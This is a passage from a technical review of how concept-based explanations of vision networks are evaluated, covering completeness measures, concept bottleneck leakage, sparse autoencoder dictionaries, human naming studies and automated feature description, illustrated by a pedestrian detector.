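A high completeness score may come largely from the measure's additional network rather than from the concepts. Kumar and Ahuja (2026) tested this in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, using explanations of known quality for the final layer of a ResNet-50 that classifies photographs of objects. This layer multiplies the activations by a set of weights for each class, so those weights explain it perfectly. The worst explanation consisted of random directions with random importances. With a trained network of the kind that Yeh and colleagues use, the perfect explanation reproduced the ResNet's top answer for 9.02% of images, and the random one for 97.6%.

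Part of this reversal may come from how Kumar and Ahuja adapted the measure. They rebuilt each class's score from that class's own directions, whereas Yeh and colleagues use one set of concepts for all classes. When Kumar and Ahuja trained the additional network with a different objective, both explanations scored about 6%. But random directions should never score 97.6%, so anyone who reports a completeness score should also report the score for the same number of random directions.

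Their own measure, SURF, has no trained part. It adds up the concept values, weighted by their importances, and compares the result with the network's output for every class. Comparing every class matters because when the directions were right but the importances were random, the top class still matched for 97.5% of images, even though the probabilities differed by an average of 0.862 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). An explanation that gets the top class right but the confidence badly wrong would be of little help in predicting which pedestrians a detector misses.

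Kumar and Ahuja then scored seven methods that extract concepts from a network without a list. On the same photographs, a method called ICE matched the network's top answer 98.9% of the time, but its error in the probabilities was 0.628. The smallest error, for a sparse autoencoder, was 0.195. These are poor results for methods that earlier measures had rated as faithful. However, the tests covered only the final layer and allowed each method only five concepts per class. SURF also has the same form as the layer it was tested on, so the layer's own weights were guaranteed a perfect score. The experiments did not include fixed lists, which might do better or worse.

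### How long a list people can use

Adding concepts to a list may raise its completeness, but it also makes the list harder to use. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 people to look at photographs, tick the listed concepts they could see, and guess which of four scenes the network had predicted. An explanation converted the ticked concepts into a score for each scene. Other participants saw ten example images for each scene instead of concepts.

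| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Network's answer predicted | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example images | – | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

For the concept lists, the predictions follow from the boxes people ticked. When asked how many concepts they would want in an explanation, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and 6% chose 64.

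The researchers conclude that explanations should contain no more than 32 concepts. This limit is more a preference than a point at which recognition fails, because they did not test recognition with longer lists, and accuracy hardly changed between 8 and 32. The participants were members of the public, and a trained inspector with more time might cope with more concepts. The more worrying result is that people missed so many concepts that the lists helped them only slightly more than example images did. This happened even though the study included only photographs for which the explanation, given the correct concepts, led to the network's actual answer.

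The manufacturer needs a list of concepts that covers what the network responds to but is short enough to use. Broden has more than a thousand concepts and still lacks many, while a declaration that an inspector has to apply to street scenes can probably contain a few dozen at most. One way to shorten the list is to look for the few concepts that matter to a particular decision.

### The smallest sets that keep or change an answer

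In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) search for two kinds of minimal concept set. An abductive explanation is a set of concepts that preserves the network's answer when every other concept on the list is erased from the network's activations. A contrastive explanation is a set whose erasure changes the answer. A set is minimal if no smaller part of it would do the same. In one example, keeping only "harbour" preserved the answer "ship".

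This goes further than TCAV because it tests combinations of concepts and removes concepts entirely instead of nudging them. But a list of 300 concepts has 2³⁰⁰ combinations, too many to test one by one. To make the search manageable, Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the network away from its original answer. They can then test each set with a single run of the network's last layers. They report evidence that supports this assumption for their models, but the assumption would fail for any network in which one concept counts against another, as in the example with odd numbers.

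The method also needs a direction for each concept, which it gets from CLIP. The researchers put captions that mention the concept through CLIP's text encoder and average the results. They then fit two linear maps, one from the vision network's activations to CLIP's space and one back. To erase "harbour", they convert an image's activations into CLIP's space, remove the component along that concept's direction, convert the result back, and run the network's last layers on it to get an answer.

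The study covered a zero-shot CLIP classifier, two ResNet18s and two VGG19s, with lists of 150 to 300 concepts. An image could have hundreds or thousands of explanations, but ten or fewer were enough to cover every image in most of the groups examined, such as all correctly classified cars. Explanations with one or two concepts generally covered more images than longer ones. People can easily use ten short explanations, so this looks like a good way to cover many images while keeping the explanations usable.

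The coverage figures leave out some images because the researchers kept only those for which the complete list of concepts was a valid explanation. For an abductive explanation, this means that the network's answer must stay the same after the conversion to CLIP and back when the whole list is kept. If an answer depends on a cue that CLIP does not register, the conversion may remove the cue and change the answer, in which case the image is excluded. The clothing texture could easily be such a cue. An assessor should therefore count the excluded images, since they are the most likely to involve something the list can't express.

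Unlisted cues can also survive the erasure. One of the three erasure methods removes only the parts of the activations that point in the directions of the listed concepts. The remainder may help preserve the answer, so a set of concepts that appears sufficient may be sufficient only together with this remainder. The assessor can easily check whether the remainder alone preserves the answer by erasing every concept on the list.

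Some explanations are hard to believe. For satellite images of annual crops, "fairy" and "coal" were among the five explanations that covered the most images. For ships, one explanation combined "boat", "wreck" and "sea" with "sausage". Canizales and colleagues treat such cases as signs that a network relies on irrelevant concepts, but suggest that the poor results for VGG19 may come from inaccurate linear maps. Inaccurate maps can't explain the crop and ship results, because the network studied there was CLIP itself. A simpler possibility is that CLIP's direction for "sausage" also responds to something in pictures of ships.

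### Networks that have to decide through named concepts

Engineers can also build a network that must base its decisions on a list of concepts. Koh and colleagues proposed these concept bottleneck models in 2020. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) describes how one part of the model scores an image on each concept and a classifier then predicts the label from those scores alone. An inspector can read the scores and change them. If "upright outline" scores only 0.1 for a pedestrian in plain view, she can set it to 0.9 and see whether the predicted label changes.

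The early models learned from images in which people had labeled each attribute, which is expensive. In many newer ones, a language model lists attributes for each class name to serve as the concepts, and a vision-language model such as CLIP provides the scores. Tapli and colleagues note that the bottleneck often makes a model less accurate than an unrestricted classifier.

In this design, the classifier receives only the concept scores, but a score can carry more information than its name suggests. Researchers call this leakage, and it means the design does not guarantee completeness. Suppose the score for "upright outline" is 0.91 when the clothing texture is present and 0.89 when it is absent. An inspector would read both as "outline present", but the classifier can separate them with a threshold of 0.90, and it will do so if the texture helps to predict the label. Rounding the scores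 to yes or no would stop this leak, although a pattern of yes-or-no answers across many concepts could still carry unnamed information.

In many recent models the leakage is far worse, because both stages are linear. Suppose an image has two activations, a and b, and the model computes two concept scores, s₁ = a + b and s₂ = a − b. The classifier can recover the activations exactly, since a = (s₁ + s₂)/2 and b = (s₁ − s₂)/2. It can then make the same predictions it would have made without the concepts, regardless of what the scores are called. In general, if W_c turns the activations f(x) into concept scores and W_f turns the scores into a prediction, the prediction is W_f W_c f(x), a single linear classifier applied to f(x). If there are as many independent scores as activations, the bottleneck does not restrict this classifier at all. A much shorter list of concepts would still force the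 model to discard information, but the concept names may not describe the information it keeps.

### Random words in place of concepts

Tapli and colleagues demonstrated the problem by replacing the concepts with irrelevant ones. On ImageNet100, a smaller version of ImageNet, linear models reached more than 85% accuracy with a list of random letter strings and with a list of Roman law terms. Replacing relevant concepts with random strings hardly affected accuracy. An explanation from such a model might attribute a correct answer to "hboxpfschan", and an explanation that names a sensible concept would be no more trustworthy.

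A different kind of leak comes from how some models get their training labels. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) examined VLG-CBM, which uses an object detector to mark where concepts appear in the training images. VLG-CBM assigns each concept to particular classes and looks for it only in images of those classes. If it looks for the meaningless word "blorf" only in pictures of gulls, every image marked "blorf" is a picture of a gull, and the model learns to give gulls a high "blorf" score. The model could still predict correctly from one or two concepts when all the concept names were replaced with random text. The paper also tested a version that looks for every concept in every image, which removes this source of class information.

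Tapli and colleagues propose a non-linear step in the part of the model that computes the concept scores, so the two stages no longer reduce to one linear classifier. They say that accuracy then reflects the relevance of the concepts. But a non-linear function can also preserve information unrelated to a concept's name. CLIP's similarity between a picture and a random string still varies from picture to picture, and a classifier may be able to exploit that variation.

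They also propose a check to run before training. It converts an image's concept scores into proportions that add up to 1 and measures their entropy, which is low when a few concepts stand out and high when all score about the same. With four concepts, proportions of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.17, while four equal proportions have an entropy of 1.39. Relevant lists should have lower entropy than random ones. The check can expose an unsuitable list with little computation, but it can't show whether the list is complete, because three concepts may stand out even when the answer depends on a fourth that isn't on the list.

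To reduce the loss of accuracy, some engineers add unnamed units that bypass the bottleneck, so part of each decision no longer depends on the concepts. Tapli and colleagues instead train the final classifier to imitate an unrestricted one. This avoids adding a bypass, but it also rewards the classifier for using any information in the concept scores that the concepts' names don't describe.

Their most useful recommendation for an assessor is to make comparison with irrelevant concepts a standard test. If a manufacturer's bottleneck model finds 93% of pedestrians with its real list and 91% with an equally long list of random strings, that performance is little evidence that it bases its decisions on the named concepts.

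### The detectors behind the concept scores

Even without these leaks, all the automatic methods use a network, or a direction inside one, to detect whether a concept is present in an image, and that detector has sensitivities of its own. Many of the newer methods, for example, take their concept scores from CLIP, whose standard encoders are easy to fool.

Kim and colleagues imperceptibly altered an ordinary photograph so that a network classified it as a zebra with 99% confidence, and did the same with an image of near-random noise. The TCAV scores for these images had a different distribution from those for real zebras, so concept measurements may sometimes reveal that an answer has an unusual cause. But they used a single-step attack that targeted only the class label. An attacker who also targeted the concept scores would probably be harder to detect.

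Ordinary changes to an image can also cause errors in a concept detector. Suppose the assessor takes her examples of upright outlines from the manufacturer's footage and her random images from the web. The linear classifier in TCAV may then learn to recognise the camera's processing, including its texture, because that also separates the two sets. The score for "upright outline" would rise and fall with the texture, and the list of concepts would seem to explain the network's behaviour very well. To guard against this, she could take both sets from the same camera, compress copies of the concept images, and check that the outline score stays the same while the outline remains clearly visible.

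## Extracting a network's own concepts and asking people to name them

Researchers can break a layer's activations into recurring components without choosing the concepts in advance, then show people examples of each component and ask what it represents.

An assessor who extracts the network's own concepts and asks people to name them doesn't have to guess in advance which cues a pedestrian detector uses. But she still needs to check how much of the network's activity the extracted components account for, and whether running the method again would produce the same ones.

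### From matrix factorisation to sparse autoencoders

An earlier method, *CRAFT* (2023), used matrix factorisation. The researchers cut the images that a network assigns to one class into crops and recorded each crop's activations as a row of a table, A. They then looked for two smaller tables without negative numbers, U and W, whose product U·Wᵀ is as close as possible to A. Each column of W is a direction in the layer, which they treat as a concept, and each row of U gives the amount of every concept in one crop. When a concept was hard to understand, they took the 10% of crops where it was strongest and repeated the procedure on an earlier layer to split it into sub-concepts.

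They also tested whether the concepts helped people predict a classifier's answers on new images. The concepts helped significantly in two of three tasks.

CRAFT works on one class at a time and extracts fewer concepts than the layer has dimensions. If superposition lets a layer store more features than that, a larger set is necessary. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns such a set, called a dictionary, from a layer's activations without using labels. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, describe the basic version, which has four parts:

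1. The encoder takes the activations x, multiplies them by a table of weights, adds a constant to each result, and replaces negative results with zero: z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc). The list z has one value for each dictionary entry.
2. A sparsity rule keeps most of the values in z at zero. The basic version penalises large values during training, while a TopK SAE keeps only the K largest values and sets the rest to zero.
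3. The decoder multiplies each remaining value by the direction of its entry and adds up the results: x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.
4. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|z_i|, which is the squared reconstruction error plus the penalty. The constant λ sets how much the penalty counts.

The classifier in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* produces 768 activations at each of 49 positions in a photograph. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) represents each set of 768 as a combination of a few entries from a dictionary of 8,192. One entry responds mainly to the struts between the wings of biplanes, and another to fuselage windows on business jets, though the SAE was trained without labels for either.

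### What the reconstruction leaves out

The difference x − x̂ is the part of the activations that the dictionary does not express, so even perfect names for every entry would not describe it.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, one for a pedestrian's outline and one for the clothing texture, and the dictionary has an entry for each. A pedestrian produces x = (2, 0.1). With λ = 0.4, the values that minimise the training objective are z = (1.8, 0). Giving the texture its full value of 0.1 would reduce the squared error by 0.01 but add 0.04 to the penalty, so the objective is lower when the texture is left out. If the next layer computes the pedestrian score as the first activation plus 20 times the second, the original score is 4 and the score from the reconstruction is 1.8.

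An SAE's training objective penalizes the difference between the reconstruction and the activations, regardless of how much that difference affects the network's output. The SAE can therefore easily miss a cue that is weak in the layer but has a large effect later in the network.

Researchers usually report explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces. It was 99.8% for the aircraft classifier and ranged from 71% to 90% in the six models that Colin and colleagues studied. An assessor can measure how the lost variation affects detection by running the rest of the detector on the reconstructed activations and counting the pedestrians that change from found to missed, or the reverse. The aircraft study includes a similar control to separate the effect of removing a feature from the damage done by reconstruction.

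An SAE may reconstruct a network's activity almost completely and still learn features that people cannot name. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs in 27 combinations of design, vision model and dataset. All of them explained at least 89% of the variance. The researchers also used an automatic score for how well a written description predicts a feature's activity, and it averaged between 0.02 and 0.43, where 1 is perfect. The score did not correlate strongly with reconstruction or any other standard measure. The captions used for scoring may account for some of the low scores, and the check against human judgement covered only two features.

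### Asking people where a feature responds and what it represents

Colin and colleagues put the question to people. They compared two vision transformers trained on labelled images, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, with four foundation models, which engineers adapt to many tasks. Of the four, CLIP and SigLIP learned from images paired with text, while DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone. The researchers analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 participants who passed quality checks.

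They first trained a TopK SAE on each model's final layer, using ImageNet photographs and allowing 38 active entries per image patch. The dictionaries had 3,840 entries for ViT-S and 7,680 for each of the other models. To avoid testing features that hardly matter, they trained a simple classifier on top of each model and chose 559 photographs from a wide range of categories. For each photograph, they selected the three features that contributed most to the classifier's prediction, excluding features active on more than a tenth of all patches. Some features were selected for several photographs, so each model had between 545 and 1,305 different features.

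For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image designed to activate it strongly, the nine photographs that activated it most, and heatmaps of where it responded in those photographs. In the localizability task, they then clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to respond. In the semanticity task, they described the feature in a short sentence and rated their confidence.

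Earlier studies had shown people images with high and low activation for a feature, then asked which of two new images activated it. Colin and colleagues suspected that people could answer by elimination. When they replaced the high-activation images with uninformative ones, participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, compared with 50% for guessing. The ResNet had scored slightly higher in the earlier results, but the transformer did better relative to these baselines.

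Clicking avoids this problem because there is no wrong image to eliminate. A click on a spot of average heat scores 50, and a click on the hottest spot scores 100. If 60% of a photograph is cooler than average, a score of 86 means the spot is hotter than about 89% of the photograph, and a score of 71 means it is hotter than about 77%.

The researchers scored descriptions in two ways. Plausibility is the similarity between a description and crops from the nine photographs, measured with CLIP. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature, measured with a language model. The table gives the median for each model.

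| Model | Localizability (chance 50) | Plausibility (chance 0.19) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, supervised | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B, supervised | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 |

The approach succeeded in that people did much better than chance with every model, even though they received no vocabulary and the models' designers had not tried to make the features nameable. But all four foundation models did worse than ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size, on all three measures.

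The plausibility scores are close together and harder to interpret. The median is 0.083 above chance for ViT-B and 0.069 for DINOv2, while individual scores went up to about 0.35. A description can also be plausible without being specific, because CLIP scores how well the words match the pictures and has no access to the feature itself. For example, "dog" would fit nine pictures of dogs even if the feature responded only to wet noses.

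The size of the supervised models' lead also depends on the heatmap method. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks with a different method, ViT-B stayed first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4. ViT-S fell behind both DINOv3 and CLIP. DINOv2 remained well below ViT-B, at 64.9 compared with 73.8.

Participants' confidence was highest for DINOv2, although people were worst at locating that model's features. Across the six models, confidence had a correlation of only 0.34 with plausibility and 0.30 with agreement. An assessor should therefore give little weight to an inspector's confidence in understanding a feature until the inspector has located it in new images.

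### What makes a model's features easier to understand

Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between a model's capability and any of their three measures, and they conclude that capability and how easily people can understand a model's features are largely independent. A correlation in either direction might have been expected, since a more capable model could have features that are easier to understand because it represents the world better, or harder to understand because it uses cues that people do not.

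That is a strong conclusion to draw from six models, because with so few, a correlation has to exceed about 0.8 in magnitude to be statistically significant. The correlation between plausibility and accuracy at dividing images into labelled regions was −0.77, just short of that threshold. All the correlations with this task and with ImageNet accuracy were negative, and those with a third task, grouping the parts of an object, were close to zero. The results give no reason to expect better models to be easier to understand, but they don't rule out that better models are harder to understand.

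Locality was a much better predictor. A local feature responds to a small part of an image, such as a wheel, and a diffuse one responds across much of the image. The correlation with locality was 0.91 for localizability, 0.99 for plausibility and 0.82 for agreement. Colin and colleagues suggest that a local response gives people something definite to look at, while a diffuse one makes them guess what the highlighted regions share.

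Part of this may come from the measurements. The researchers calculated locality from the same heatmaps they used to score the clicks. For the plausibility score, they cropped the photographs around the hottest point, which suits a local feature better than a diffuse one. However, plausibility results were similar with whole photographs, and the agreement score compares only people's words.

The other predictor was coarse semantic alignment, which is how well a model's similarities between broad categories match people's. For example, people might judge a buffalo to be more like a spider than like grass. On one dataset of such judgements, alignment correlated with the three measures at 0.84 to 0.85. On another, the correlations were 0.6 to 0.71 and not significant. Agreement with people on fine distinctions, such as those between species of butterfly, did not predict how well people understood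 the features. Neither did looking at the same parts of an image as people do.

Colin and colleagues tested more than thirty correlations on the same six models, so one or two could be significant by chance. The result for locality is probably too strong and consistent to be due to chance, but the result for semantic alignment is less secure. People also located DINOv3's features much better than DINOv2's, and DINOv3's training encourages local features. This gives some further support for the locality result, but the two models differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show that locality was the cause.

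The study has important gaps when applied to the pedestrian detector. It covers only each model's final layer, and a fine texture might have its own dictionary entry only in an earlier layer. All the photographs came from ImageNet, and all the features came from one type of SAE. The features mattered to an ImageNet classifier, and a pedestrian detector may use different ones. The researchers also selected features only from the dictionaries, so participants could not be shown cues that the SAEs failed to reconstruct. Nobody had to predict a model's answer from the descriptions, so the study supports claims about naming but does not test claims about prediction.

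### Whether another dictionary would contain the same features

SAE training starts from random weights, so a second run may produce a different dictionary. Colin and colleagues trained a second SAE for each model and searched it for every feature in the first. They counted two features as a match when their directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5. The share of features with a match was about 50% for CLIP and DINOv3, 65% for ViT-S, 77% for SigLIP, 80% for ViT-B and 84% for DINOv2.

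A similarity of 0.5 allows an angle of up to 60 degrees, so this standard is generous. It is still meaningful, because 7,680 random directions in a 768-dimensional layer would almost never include one that close to a given feature.

The features that reappeared were no easier for people to locate. Keeping only those features changed a model's localizability by at most 3.3 points, and lowered it for CLIP. A feature that people understand well may therefore be missing from the next dictionary.

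A description of the first dictionary can still be true, because two dictionaries can divide the same activity differently. One might have a single entry for coats, while the other has separate entries for dark and light ones. But two assessors could produce substantially different lists for the same detector, and neither could claim that hers is the network's own set of concepts. Training several dictionaries and reporting which features recur would at least show how much of a list depends on the random start. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) proposes finding more consistent concepts with sparse coding, which normally searches for the best few entries for each input instead of relying on a trained encoder.

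### Comparison with random dictionaries

An SAE produces a dictionary from any activations, so its results need a baseline. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first trained four kinds of SAE on artificial activations. Each activation combined about 20 of 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, so the correct dictionary was known.

When every direction was equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about two-thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 directions; one recovered only 3. The fourth design, TopK, which Colin and colleagues used, recovered 99.9%. In a more realistic version, where some directions were far rarer than others, all four designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

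An assessor may need the rare features most. If the detector has a separate feature for people on crutches, that feature will be active in very few street scenes, so leaving it out will hardly affect the average reconstruction error.

Korznikov and colleagues then turned to language models, where nobody knows the true features. They compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which part of the SAE stayed random or close to random. The restricted versions scored 0.87 on automatic interpretability, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting known concepts with single entries, and 0.73 against 0.72 on using entries to edit the model's behaviour.

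Calling one of these baselines "random" is somewhat misleading, because it lets each direction move as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stays at 0.8 or above. A direction within that limit can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a target at right angles to its starting point, and Colin and colleagues would count that as a match. The restricted SAEs may therefore have learned a good deal. The comparison still shows that high scores on these measures are weak evidence that an SAE has found a network's real features.

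In vision, SAE features have shown at least one clear advantage over random directions. Olson and colleagues looked for features in DINOv2 that respond to a whole category of ImageNet classes, such as whales or woodwind instruments. For each feature, they found the smallest category containing all the classes it responds to, then calculated the share of that category's classes it responds to. That share was above 99% for 479 of 491,520 SAE features, compared with 6 of the same number of random directions and none of the model's 61,440 original units.

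Only about 0.1% of the features passed, and a feature that responds to a single class passes automatically. But in one late layer, 90 features each covered every class in a category of two or more classes. A feature is very unlikely to respond to all the sharks and rays in ImageNet, and to nothing else, by chance.

### What drives a feature and what the feature changes

People usually interpret a feature by looking at the patches where it is most active. In a vision transformer, each layer mixes information from the whole image, so a feature can be strongly active at one patch because of something elsewhere in the image. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, found a feature in CLIP that they call "Despair". In one image, its strongest response was on an empty part of the floor but was caused mainly by a heap of spilled pills. The feature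 responded only when the pills appeared together with a frowning face.

To find such causes, they traced a feature's activation back through the network to the patches that contributed to it. They tested the result by adding patches from the original image to a blank one, starting with those the tracing ranked highest. The feature's activation recovered faster than when they started with the patches where the feature was most active.

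Han and colleagues also inspected 100 features in each layer by hand. For some features, the image patches with the strongest activation were not the ones causing it. These features were rare in the early layers but made up about 14% at layer 22. That percentage is a rough estimate, because the judgements were subjective and covered a small sample of one model's features. Colin and colleagues' participants were less likely to be misled in this way, because their heatmaps were made by hiding parts of each image and measuring the effect on the feature.

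Suppose a feature of the pedestrian detector is most active on the kerb next to people's feet. An engineer who looks only at the patches with the strongest activation would call it "kerb edge". But if the legs above the kerb cause the activation, the name is wrong, and testing the detector on streets without kerbs would waste time.

A correct description of what activates a feature does not show that the feature affects the output. To test that, an engineer has to change the feature and observe the result. The aircraft study sets one entry to zero, decodes the others, and runs the rest of the classifier. It compares the result with the effect of removing a random entry and with reconstruction with nothing removed. This is a good design for an assessor to copy, with missed pedestrians as the outcome. The study tested only eight features, chosen because they were easy to interpret and visually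 varied, so the test is weak evidence about the rest of the dictionary.

Their short labels can also omit a lot. One entry responds mainly to rear landing gear but also to engines, and the patches that activate it most strongly all come from Boeing 737s. "Landing gear" is a fair name for this entry, but a reader can't reliably predict from it how the entry will respond to an Airbus.

### Tests against annotated concepts

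Another way to check extracted features is to compare them with labels that people have already given to images. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) found that SAE features from CLIP predicted labels for objects, textures, backgrounds, facial attributes, emotions and actions better than methods based on automatic captions did. The features also revealed patterns that nobody had annotated. For example, about 75% of ImageNet's pictures of leatherback turtles show them on beaches, and only 15% show them under water. An engineer could use the same method to discover that most of the children in the training footage appear near schools, without having thought to check for schools.

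Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, added a stricter test. They matched each annotated attribute with up to three dictionary entries that together were active on the images with that attribute. Then they used an image generator to change one attribute of a picture, such as turning a bird's plain breast into a spotted one, and checked whether the matched entries responded. If the "spotted" entries switch on in 60% of the edited pairs and the "plain" entries switch off in 50%, the score is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 out of a possible 2.

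The test used 2,933 pairs of bird pictures and 2,534 pairs of everyday scenes from which the generator had removed an object. Trained SAEs responded in the right direction, while untrained ones and random activations scored close to zero. An established measure of whether a feature responds to similar images barely distinguished the trained SAEs from the other two. The new test is therefore better evidence that vision SAEs learn something about the properties people recognise.

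The SAEs still did much worse at matching the annotations than simple classifiers trained on the same activations to detect each attribute. The activations contained the information, but the dictionaries did not isolate it in a few entries. When Klotz and colleagues allowed up to 20 entries per attribute, half of the attributes used five or fewer, and a few needed more than ten. Someone who names entries one at a time could miss an attribute spread over several.

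Larger dictionaries did not reliably help. With a TopK SAE on the bird pictures, matches with the annotations improved as the dictionary grew, but the response to edited images peaked early and then fell sharply. A larger dictionary is more likely to contain entries that match an attribute in a given set of images by chance. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size, although a smaller dictionary has less room for unusual cues.

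Like Network Dissection, these tests cannot assess a feature that has no annotation. Klotz and colleagues suggest that some unmatched entries represent low-level or background properties that still matter to the network. An entry for the clothing texture would be one of these.

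## Writing open-ended descriptions of features and testing them

When a unit or dictionary entry matches no annotation, an engineer can still describe it in her own words. But a layer may have thousands of units and entries, so researchers increasingly use models to write the descriptions.

### Captions for the strongest responses

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, which writes a phrase to describe each unit. The paper presents it as the first method to generate compositional descriptions of individual features, meaning phrases that combine several properties. MILAN uses the images that activate a unit most, masked to show only the regions where the unit responded. According to *DeViL* (2023), MILAN was trained on more than 50,000 descriptions that people wrote for such regions in the top 15 images for each unit of several well-known networks.

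*MAMI* (2024) gives the rule for choosing a description d for a set of masked images E. MILAN picks the d that maximises

log p(d | E) − log p(d)

The first term is high if people shown these images are likely to write d. The second is high if people often write d whatever they are shown, so subtracting it penalises vague phrases. Suppose the masked images show dogs' noses. "Dog" has a probability of 0.20 given these images and 0.10 in general, while "wet nose" has a probability of 0.05 given these images and 0.001 in general. "Dog" is therefore twice as likely as usual and "wet nose" fifty times as likely, so MILAN chooses "wet nose".

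*CoSy* (2024) adds that engineers can multiply the second term by a weight. The description therefore depends on this weight as well as on the unit. In the example, "wet nose" is chosen only if the weight is above about 0.3.

MILAN can produce phrases that aren't on a fixed list, but it learned to write them from people's descriptions of visible regions. *CoSy* points out that this limits its use beyond the data those people saw. In the pedestrian example, annotators looking at highlighted coats would have written about coats rather than the clothing texture, so MILAN would have had no example of the texture to learn from. Researchers checked MILAN by comparing its output with human descriptions, which would not reveal the omission.

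### Matching responses against a large set of words

*CLIP-Dissect* (2022) dispenses with human descriptions by using CLIP. The method labels a unit in three steps:

1. Use CLIP to score how well each image in a large collection matches each word or phrase in a candidate set.
2. Record the unit's average activation on each image.
3. Choose the candidate whose scores are most similar, across all the images, to the unit's activations.

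For example, a unit's activations on three images might be 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8. If CLIP's scores for the same images are 0.30, 0.18 and 0.28 for "coat" but 0.17, 0.31 and 0.20 for "car", the unit's label is "coat", because the "coat" scores are high and low on the same images as the activations.

The candidate words still come from a fixed list, but nobody has to annotate images for them, so an engineer can add a thousand in minutes. Adding "compression texture" would help only if CLIP gave that phrase higher scores on images with the texture.

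### Agents that run experiments

Captioning and matching both rely on existing images. In street footage, coats, legs and kerbs tend to appear together, so the images alone may not show which of them a unit responds to. Rott Shaham and colleagues addressed this in 2024 with MAIA, a language-model agent that can make new images and measure a unit's response to them.

*AnyBottle* (2026) prints the instructions for a compact version. The agent can retrieve the photographs that most activate a unit, generate pictures from text, edit existing pictures and record the unit's activation on any of them. The instructions tell it to test one to three prompts or edits at a time and to revise its hypotheses after each result. It stops when it is confident, or when it is prompted to conclude after 25 rounds, and returns a description and a short label.

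Such experiments could show whether a unit that is most active on the kerb responds to the legs above it. If the activation stays at 0.9 when the agent removes the kerb but falls to 0.1 when it hides the legs, "kerb edge" is the wrong name. A captioning model could not have revealed this error from photographs in which legs always appear beside a kerb.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a later agent, based on MAIA, that can reuse results from earlier experiments in its code. It also has a tool that summarises what a set of images has in common, including non-semantic properties. This tool would be well suited to describing the clothing texture if the model behind it could detect it.

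In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) ran MAIA with GPT-4o on 100 units of a ResNet-50 for about $65 and 100 units of a vision transformer for about $116. At those prices, describing a dictionary of 8,192 entries, the size in the aircraft study, would cost between $5,300 and $9,500. Reliability was more of a problem than cost, since MAIA produced no description for roughly 10 of the ResNet units and 20 of the transformer units on the first run.

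Edited images can also mislead the agent. An image editor that removes a coat may redraw fine detail elsewhere in the picture, including traces of the camera's processing. If the activation then falls, the agent may wrongly attribute the fall to the coat's removal. An engineer can test for this by running a photograph through the editor without requesting any changes and measuring whether the activation stays the same.

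### Checking a description on generated images

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, made this kind of experiment a routine check on every description. Their method has three stages:

1. Select: keep a unit only if its 99th-percentile activation is far above its median, by a factor of 10 in the main experiments, and take the 20 images that activate it most.
2. Hypothesise: crop the most active regions, group similar crops, and use CLIP to find the two concepts on a list that best match each group.
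3. Verify: generate images from each concept and measure the activation rate, which is the share of these images that activate the unit more strongly than 99% of ordinary photographs do. Discard concepts whose rate is below the average.

For one unit, the second stage produced two labels, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Images generated from the first label activated the unit 26% of the time and those from the second 98%, so only the second was kept. Both labels came from the images that most activated the unit, which shows that matching those images doesn't guarantee that a label describes what the unit responds to.

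On a ResNet-50, the concepts the new method kept had an average activation rate of 86.3%, compared with 57.9% for CLIP-Dissect, 46.1% for a version of MILAN and 45.0% for Network Dissection. These figures exaggerate the new method's advantage, because it discards concepts with a low activation rate and is then scored on activation rate. Suppose four concepts have rates of 90%, 80%, 50% and 20%, an average of 60%. Discarding the two below the average raises it to 85% without improving any description.

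Without the verification stage, the method scored 72.9%, which is fairer to compare with CLIP-Dissect's 57.9%. Some of that lead may come from the first stage, which drops units that have no clear preference and are probably harder to describe. The method also takes its concepts from a list, so it is open-ended only in that its last stage would work on any description.

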